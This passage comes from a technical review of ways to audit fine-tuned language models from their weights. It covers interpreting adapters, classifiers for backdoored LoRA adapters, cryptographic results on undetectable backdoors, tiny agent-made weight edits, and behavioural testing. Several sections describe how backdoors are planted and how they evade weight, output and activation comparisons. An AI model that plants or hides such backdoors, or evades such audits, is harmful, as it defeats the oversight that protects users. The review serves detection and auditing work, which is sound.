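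They also changed the design to fix a weakness Goel and colleagues had pointed out. Once the weight difference is part of the model, the interpreting adapter can no longer access the base model's behaviour separately from the fine-tune's. The new version, DAIA, gives each adapted layer two inputs, the output of the base weights and the amount the fine-tune adds to it.

The hardest test used both models and safety categories that were absent from training. These are the shares of correct answers:

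| Method | Qwen3-14B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Always giving the most common training label | 48.4% | 51.0% |
| Simple classifier of the model's activations | 45.0% | 47.1% |
| Ordinary introspection adapter | 47.0% | 43.6% |
| DAIA | 56.3% | 51.9% |

For Gemma, DAIA was barely better than always giving the same answer. This comparison slightly understates DAIA's performance, because a constant answer never detects any other kind of change. On a measure that counts each label equally, DAIA scored 43.5 for Qwen and 26.3 for Gemma, while the constant answer scored 21.7 and 22.5. In familiar categories, DAIA beat the constant answer by seven or eight percentage points on unseen models. All these results are fairly uncertain because the test set contained only about a tenth of the adapters.

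Yoshida and colleagues acknowledge that the simple classifier remains competitive. It scored higher than DAIA on average for familiar models in new categories. An introspection adapter can also explain what changed, but the explanation is useful only if it is accurate.

### When a description ignores the weights

Swadha, Shekar and colleagues (2026), in *From LoRA to Language*, found a good way to check whether a description comes from the weights, which is to swap the adapter for another and see whether the description gets worse. They studied adapters that replace "skill documents", written instructions for a type of task, and tried to reconstruct the documents. Two methods encoded the adapter's weights as input for a writing model, and two others attached the adapter to its base model and trained the combined model to write the document. The scores are the share of the original's key instructions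 that the new document contained:

| Method | Right adapter | Another skill's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding the weights, smaller writer | 22.7% | 22.5% |
| Encoding the weights, larger writer | 20.9% | 23.1% |
| Running the adapter | 38.7% | 1.5% |
| Running the adapter, with retrieved text as a hint | 43.7% | 1.3% |

The swap shows that the first two methods' documents hardly depended on the encoded weights, though both methods seem moderately successful without that check. The weights did contain the necessary information, since a separate encoder picked the right document out of 237 for all 37 test skills, but the writers had not learned to use it.

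Running the adapter worked well mainly when training had stored the document's text in it. Swadha and colleagues think adapters usually learn only from answers written using the document. For those adapters, the trained writers recovered just 1% to 2% of the instructions.

### Classifying adapters as clean or backdoored

Anyone screening thousands of uploads may only need to know which ones to examine. A classifier can identify these without running the models. However, LoRA stores each update as the product of two thin matrices, and scaling one up and the other down by the same factor leaves the product unchanged. As with hidden units, this means many different files can contain the same update. *W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) converts all these versions to one standard form, then predicts an adapter's attributes and performance from it. Most backdoor classifiers avoid the problem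 by using the product or its singular values.

In *PEFTGuard*, Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024) built a collection of 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters. Their classifier, also called PEFTGuard, uses a small neural network to examine an adapter's complete updates to the query and value matrices. For Llama 2 7B, these updates are 64 matrices of 4,096 by 4,096. When the training and test adapters had the same kind of backdoor, the classifier was at least 98% accurate. In one test, it reached 97% accuracy with 100 training adapters.

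It did much worse on unfamiliar backdoors. Four sets of adapters misclassified news articles when the text contained a fixed sentence, a rare word, an unusual sentence structure or a biblical style. Each row shows the accuracy of a classifier trained on one of these:

| Trained on | Fixed sentence | Rare word | Sentence structure | Biblical style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | 98.3% | 54.3% | 54.3% | 64.3% |
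| Rare word | 50.0% | 100% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Sentence structure | 61.3% | 56.7% | 99.3% | 95.3% |
| Biblical style | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 100% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The classifiers ranked unfamiliar adapters better than these figures suggest. The one trained on fixed sentences ranked a randomly chosen biblical-style backdoor above a randomly chosen clean adapter 96.5% of the time, so its main problem was a badly placed threshold. But an investigator with no examples of the new attack wouldn't know where to move it. Training on three kinds of backdoor and averaging the weights of three classifiers raised accuracy on the fourth kind to 90–95%.

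In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) use far fewer features. For each of four attention matrices in one layer, they calculate the update's norm, its largest singular value, that value's share of the total, how evenly the singular values are spread, and the kurtosis of the entries. A logistic model turns these 20 numbers into the probability that the adapter is poisoned. They expected the largest singular value to have a bigger share in poisoned adapters because a simple link from trigger to response can dominate the update.

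They trained a separate classifier for each of three base models with two to three billion weights, using 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters per classifier. Each classifier correctly classified all 100 of its test adapters. But the test adapters had the same two triggers, poisoning rates and sources of clean data as the training adapters. Each test also included only 50 clean adapters, so a true false-positive rate of nearly 6% is still possible.

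The most useful feature was different for each base model. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) found a similar problem with a single measure, how much the update's size varies between matrices. It separated clean from poisoned adapters perfectly on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, but on the seven-billion version it ranked a poisoned adapter above a clean one only 65% of the time, because the random seed affected the measure more than the poisoning did.

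On a small Llama model, the original measure was almost useless, at 56%, but the average size of the updates separated the two groups perfectly. That test had only six adapters, so any given measure had at least a one in twenty chance of separating them perfectly by luck. Even on the original Qwen model, a threshold set for rank-16 adapters missed every poisoned adapter of rank 8 and flagged every clean one of rank 32. Lelle suggests setting a threshold for each rank, which is practical because the rank is in the adapter's configuration file.

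PEFTGuard is more limited because it needs a new classifier for a base model with matrices of a different shape. The method from Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also needs labelled adapters for each new model family, so neither approach is ready to use when a new base model comes out.

### Backdoors or the way they were made?

A backdoor classifier can learn a feature that does not reliably indicate a backdoor. The clearest evidence comes from a test of PEFTGuard on AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA that adjusts the rank during training. A classifier trained on ordinary LoRA adapters separated the backdoored AdaLoRA adapters from the clean ones perfectly but in the wrong order, giving every backdoored adapter a lower backdoor score than every clean one. When Sun and colleagues trained PEFTGuard on AdaLoRA adapters instead, its accuracy was 100%.

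Another possibility is that classifiers recognise narrow, repetitive training. The clean adapters made by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues had learned tasks such as mathematics and answering questions, while the poisoned ones had also learned to respond to a trigger. A harmless adapter that gives a fixed reply to a product code might look much like the poisoned ones. The control models that Petrowitsch and colleagues used, which saw the trigger but learned only normal answers, would help test this. They point out that TrojAI, an older collection of backdoored models, already includes clean models of this kind.

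The evidence is mixed on whether DIT recognises behaviour. It named topics and handled triggers that were absent from its training, which would be hard to do by memorising examples. But the same AI model answered the same 270 questions for every topic, and the adapter failed completely on fine-tunes made in a different way. The introspection adapters depend less on one way of making fine-tunes, and their success on AuditBench is better evidence that they recognise behaviour.

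### Checking a description

A description is easiest to check when it predicts observable behavior. If an adapter's output describes a fine-tune as more likely to help with fraud, an investigator can send requests about fraud to the fine-tune and its base model and compare the replies. This takes fewer requests than testing every category, so even an unreliable description can save work.

A behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger is harder to confirm. Suppose DIT's description of a fine-tune is that it has learned to talk about basketball, but the model answers 20 questions without mentioning the sport. Either the description is wrong or the questions didn't contain the trigger, and DIT can't supply the trigger. The investigator could look for candidate triggers in the input directions of the weight difference, as Petrowitsch and colleagues did, and try each one.

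The investigator should also apply the interpreting adapter to harmless fine-tunes of the same base. If it describes several of them in the same way, its description of the suspect model is weak evidence.

Automatic grading adds some uncertainty. In the tests by Swadha and colleagues, one AI judge found 43.7% of the original instructions in the best method's documents, and another found 61.5% in the same documents. The first judge rated 39% of the documents' content as unsupported by the originals.

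Even a description that works in practice may not come from the weights. Swadha and colleagues had an AI agent compare a base model with its fine-tune on household tasks in a text-based game and write instructions based on the differences. The instructions recovered 58% to 71% of the improvement from fine-tuning. But when the right behaviour was easy to guess, an agent did equally well without seeing the fine-tune, using only feedback on how well its instructions worked.

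## Why weights do not settle behaviour

In principle, an investigator who has both a fine-tune and its base shouldn't have to rely on descriptions of uncertain accuracy. A model's outputs come from its weights, so whatever training did to the outputs must be somewhere in the weight difference. Atkinson (2024), in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, writes that a network's weights, together with its architecture, "fully specify its behavior over all possible input distributions". The full argument goes like this:

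1. The weights and the architecture determine a model's output for every input.
2. If two models have the same architecture, any difference between their outputs must come from the difference between their weights.
3. Anyone who has the base model and the complete weight difference can therefore work out every change in behaviour.

Steps 1 and 2 are correct, except that behaviour also depends on the settings used to run the model. One useful consequence is that two bit-identical checkpoints behave the same way under the same settings. Step 3 is wrong because it assumes that people can find out from the weights whatever the weights determine. A public encryption key also determines its secret key, but encryption works because nobody can calculate the secret key from it in a reasonable time.

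Trying every input is not an option. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of twenty tokens.

Reading the weights directly can fail even in ordinary cases. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, gave the AI model GPT-6 Astra the middle layers of three small language models, trained one each on Python code, romanised Japanese and English. Astra identified the training language in all six attempts. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, repeated the test with Claude Opus 5.5 on newly trained models of the same three kinds, and Claude answered "English" all 15 times. The weights of the Python and Japanese models presumably still contained the right answer. In every run, Claude did find each model's copying heads, the attention components that repeat earlier text, so it could read some of the structure.

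### Backdoors that nobody can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that the difficulty of judging a model's behaviour from its weights can be fundamental. They studied classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, with a backdoor that lets the holder of a secret key change the answer by slightly altering an input.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" includes a theorem that applies to any classifier. The theorem assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of cryptography depends on them. Under this assumption, someone can plant a backdoor so that nobody without the key can find a single input on which the altered and original models differ, even with a complete description of the altered model.

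That is a direct counterexample to step 3. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide this backdoor from someone reading the weights, so an investigator might well see that something had been added. But even a complete list of the additions would not let the investigator find an input that activates it.

Another of their theorems shows that a backdoor can be planted so that no efficient algorithm, given the weights and the training data, can tell whether the model has one. This theorem is much narrower, covering only networks with a single hidden layer of random weights. The proof for one type of network assumes that finding short vectors in arbitrary lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) is hard. The proof for the other type assumes that finding a group of mutually connected points hidden in a large random graph is hard.

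Both assumptions remain unproven, but nobody has published an efficient algorithm that refutes either. A fast algorithm for lattices with special algebraic structure would not refute the lattice assumption, which concerns arbitrary lattices.

Goldwasser and colleagues call the hidden version a proof of concept, and it does not carry over directly to released language models. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that pretrained models have many layers and that their weights don't follow the kind of known random distribution that the proof requires. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that later researchers extended the guarantee to some language models using indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic technique for scrambling a program without changing what it does. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* describes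 this technique as still impractical. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* studies deep networks and a stricter standard, under which even unlimited computing power would not help the investigator.

The theorem about hidden backdoors also leaves out the clean parent model, which an investigator of a fine-tune usually has. With the parent, the investigator can see exactly which weights changed. But every fine-tune changes weights, so a change alone is no reason for suspicion.

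These results rule out a detector that catches every possible backdoor, but the experiments on backdoors made by ordinary fine-tuning suggest that many of them are not hard to find.

If detection is impossible, a user can still try to make a backdoor harmless. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest adding random noise to each input and averaging the model's answers, which works if the noise is larger than the alteration that activates the backdoor. This method is less clear for text, which has no equally natural form of small noise. Training the model a little further is not a reliable remedy. They prove that any network can be converted into one that computes the same function but that gradient descent does not change. A developer could instead prove that it trained the model honestly, but the proof would have to cover the random numbers used in training as well as the data and the code.

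### Small changes with large effects

A small difference in weights can produce a large change in behaviour. In November 2026, Takehi and colleagues at MIT reported that they had asked Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, better at mathematics without ordinary training. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, and the model's score on the 500 problems of MATH-500 rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

The unedited model tended to repeat itself until it ran out of space. Franzen (2026), in *'Like gene editing for neural networks'*, reports that 93% of its answers reached the limit of 32,768 tokens, compared with 33% after the edit. Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, analysed the edited checkpoint and found that only 64 columns had changed in each of two matrices. The change to those columns has rank one:

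W′ = W − 6uuᵀW,

where u is a direction in the residual stream with length 1. If a column used to add 0.1 along u, it now adds 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.5. The edit thus reverses this part of the column's contribution and makes it five times as strong.

The sixfold rise in the score does not mean the model became six times better at mathematics. With its reasoning mode switched off, the unedited model already scored 41.0% in Syed's tests. *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) notes that Astra couldn't meaningfully improve the mathematics of Gemma 3 270M, a small model that rarely gets stuck in loops. Still, a model that finishes most of its answers behaves very differently from one that almost never does.

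Syed then tested how much the size of an edit matters. He trained the same Qwen model on its own correct answers but let only a chosen set of weights change. These are the scores with the reasoning mode on and a limit of 4,096 tokens:

| Weights changed | How Syed chose them | MATH-500 score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 15.4% |
| 140 | Largest gradients | 39.0% |
| 1,398 | At random | 16.3% |
| 1,398 | Largest gradients | 42.9% |
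| 139,750 | At random | 43.4% |
| 139,750 | Largest gradients | 45.5% |
| 409 million | Ordinary LoRA | 41.0% |

Changing 140 weights, or 0.000016% of the model, had nearly the same effect as a LoRA that changed 409 million. Changing 1,398 weights in random positions had almost no effect. The number of changed weights is therefore a poor predictor of how much behaviour changes, at least for a behaviour as easy to shift as this one.

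The effect of changing a weight depends on the value it multiplies. Most of the 140 weights multiply hidden values that hardly vary from token to token. One of these values averages −2.69, with a standard deviation of 0.07. Adding 0.01 to a weight that multiplies this value shifts the residual stream by about −0.027 at every token. The same change to a weight whose input varies around zero would shift it up at some tokens and down at others. The norm of the weight difference does not reflect this, because it counts equal changes equally, whatever values the weights multiply.

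Syed checked this explanation on a related edit that changed only four columns of weights. With three fixed vectors added to its residual stream, the original model scored 45.8% on 96 problems, compared with 11.5% without them and 42.7% for the edited model. The edited model finished more of its answers, so the vectors did not reproduce every effect of the edit.

A larger change in the same direction doesn't always have a larger effect. With a limit of 32,768 tokens, Syed's 139,750-weight edit scored 45.6% at full strength and 46.7% at half strength. Adding the half-strength version to Astra's edit raised Astra's score from 52.1% to 62.2%, but adding the full-strength version lowered it to 49.7%.

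Different weight changes can also produce similar changes in behaviour. In Kundu's replication, Claude raised the same Qwen model's score from 6.7% to 58.1% by changing the final step that turns the residual stream into token scores, whereas Astra had changed two layers in the middle of the network. Barry chose weights by linear programming, a standard optimisation method, and got the same result as Astra while changing an eighth as many weights.

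### A small share of harmful data

Knowing how much harmful data went into a fine-tune doesn't settle its behaviour either. Jeliński, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on mixtures of a harmless dataset and a harmful one, with three runs for each mixture. For comparison, they merged a model trained only on the harmless data with one trained only on the harmful data, in the same proportions. The table gives the changes from the base model in agreement with stereotypes and, for the trained models, in harmful replies:

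| Harmful share | Stereotypes, merged | Stereotypes, trained | Harmful replies, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.036 | 0.040 | −0.051 |
| 10% | 0.182 | 0.496 | 0.270 |
| 30% | 0.323 | 0.644 | 0.313 |
| 50% | 0.471 | 0.688 | 0.350 |
| 100% | 0.673 | 0.682 | 0.495 |

In the trained models, the first 10% of harmful data produced 71% of the full rise in stereotype agreement, while a 10% harmful share in the merged models produced only 23% of the rise. This is probably because a merge moves the weights only a tenth of the way towards the harmful model, whereas training repeats the harmful examples until the model has learned much from them, even when there are few.

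An estimate of the training mixture could therefore be fairly accurate and still miss a large difference in behaviour. WARP, Huang and colleagues' method for estimating the mixture, was off by about ten percentage points on average for GPT-2. Here, a difference of that size separates a model trained on no harmful data from one that had already picked up most of the bias.

The experiment covers only one model and one deliberately harmful dataset, and it does not compare how far the weights moved. Jeliński and colleagues mainly wanted to test a measure of bias based on activations. That measure also changed sharply between 0% and 10% harmful data, but it barely tracked stereotype agreement among the models that had seen some harmful data. They warn that a small value means only that the method has detected no shift, and is not evidence that the model is safe.

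### Distillation leaves no link

Behaviour can also pass from one model to another without leaving any connection between their weights. In distillation, a student model learns from text or probabilities produced by a teacher model. The training software calculates each update from those outputs and the student's current weights, without using the teacher's weights. If two teachers with different weights gave the same outputs, training on either set would produce the same student.

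In distillation, a student model that starts from its own random weights counts as independent of its teacher. Bin Adil and Aamir call distillation "invisible to weight forensics by construction".

In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Comparing weights can neither confirm nor refute the accusation. The leading American companies keep the weights of their best models private, and even with a leaked copy, a test would be expected to find the models unrelated whether or not the Chinese companies had used American outputs.

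A weight comparison can draw attention to the wrong company. It would link DeepSeek's DS-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B to Alibaba but would not show that the model was trained on outputs from R1.

Other evidence, such as the teacher company's records of who requested which answers, is more useful here. Similarities between the student's and teacher's outputs can support a case, but they are ambiguous because the student's developer may have trained on text that somebody else generated with the teacher. If the developer had published checkpoints from just before and after the distillation, an investigator could test whether training on the recorded answers would have moved the weights in the observed direction, much as SELECT does with candidate texts. However, similar answers from another source might match that direction just as well.

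### One set of weights, several behaviours

A language model's weights determine how likely each next token is, given the text so far. What a user sees also depends on how the surrounding software chooses tokens, what text it adds to the conversation, and what it allows the model to do.

One such setting is the sampling temperature, T, which controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. A token with score z has a probability proportional to e^(z/T). If there are two possible tokens, with scores of 2 and 0, the less likely one has a probability of 12% at a temperature of 1 and 27% at a temperature of 2. Editing the weights to halve both scores would have the same effect as doubling the temperature.

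Some of the gain in Kundu's experiment came from Claude rescaling the model's final normalisation, which raised the effective temperature. This edit alone increased the MATH-500 score from 6.7% to between 20.9% and 22.1%. A weight comparison would show that the model had been modified, but changing the temperature setting could produce the same behaviour without altering any weights.

The length limit matters just as much. These are Syed's results for two edited versions of the same Qwen model, counting only finished and correct answers:

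| Version | Limit of 4,096 tokens | Limit of 32,768 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Astra's edit | 6.7% | 52.1% |
| Syed's 1,398-weight edit | 39.5% | 45.7% |

Which version is better at mathematics depends entirely on how long the software lets it write.

A system prompt, the hidden instruction that precedes a conversation, can change what a model says it is. Rio 3.5 mostly called itself Nex when its built-in system prompt was removed. A company could also use a system prompt to make an unmodified model promote the company's products, and comparing weights would not reveal this.

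Tools affect the consequences of what a model writes. A model that sometimes writes a command to delete files does little harm in a chat window, but can do a lot if the software runs the command automatically. Reports on a checkpoint's behaviour should therefore include the settings, the system prompt and the available tools.

### Combining weights with behavioural tests

Running the model tests its behaviour only on the inputs that somebody tries. If 1,000 prompts produce no harmful reply, the true rate on similar prompts could still be about 0.3%. A backdoor would not show up if none of the prompts contained its trigger.

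The main advantage of weight comparisons is that they don't need the trigger. They can also greatly shorten the search for it. Finding a one-word trigger by trial and error could mean testing more than 72,000 words, and a two-word trigger has over five billion possible combinations. Petrowitsch and colleagues' search narrowed these to one or two candidates for four of their six backdoors. Their control models showed that only running the model could confirm a candidate.

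Comparing weights and comparing outputs also fail in different cases. The silent backdoors that Petrowitsch and colleagues built escaped the output and activation comparisons but not the weight comparison. Reordering the hidden units, or training only the layers that read the residual stream, escaped the weight comparison but not the other two. No single method withstood both kinds of evasion.

The MIT experiments show how running a model can help interpret its weights. Takehi and colleagues gave Astra pairs of fine-tunes of Gemma 3 270M, in which one model was sycophantic, meaning it tended to agree with the user. Astra failed to identify the sycophantic model from the weights alone in all four attempts. When it was also shown which words the models attended to in prompts it had written, it was right for all three pairs. In Kundu's replication with newly trained pairs, Claude was right six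 times out of six from the weights alone, which had a 1 in 64 chance of happening by guessing. Weights alone can therefore sometimes suggest which model is sycophantic, but confirming that Claude was right and Astra wrong required knowing how the models behaved.

Astra's mathematics edit also depended on running the model. Franzen reports that the most successful attempt used 50 rounds of evaluation, each with up to hundreds of examples, and took 20.3 hours.

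An investigator can combine the two kinds of evidence by using the weights to choose what to test, then running the fine-tune and its base on the same prompts with the same settings. The base is necessary because it may already have the suspected behaviour. The conclusions depend on both results:

| Weight comparison | Behavioural tests | Reasonable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Files are bit-identical | Outputs differ | The cause is chance, the settings or the software |
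| Suggests a behaviour | Only the fine-tune shows it | The fine-tune acquired the behaviour, at least under these conditions |
| Suggests a behaviour | Neither model shows it | The tests lack the trigger, or the interpretation is wrong |
| Suggests nothing | Only the fine-tune shows a new behaviour | The fine-tune acquired the behaviour, and the weight method missed it |
| Suggests nothing | Neither model shows anything unusual | There is no evidence of a problem, but one may exist |

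When a behaviour appears, the investigator can test which part of the weight difference causes it. A part is sufficient if adding it to the base model produces the behaviour, and necessary if removing it from the fine-tuned model stops the behaviour.

However, testing parts of an edit separately can miss most of its effect, because the effects of the parts may not be additive. Syed split his 1,398-weight edit into groups of 888 and 510 weights and counted how many of 500 problems the model finished reasoning about. The model finished about 60 with the larger group alone, about 65 with the smaller group alone, and about 342 with both.
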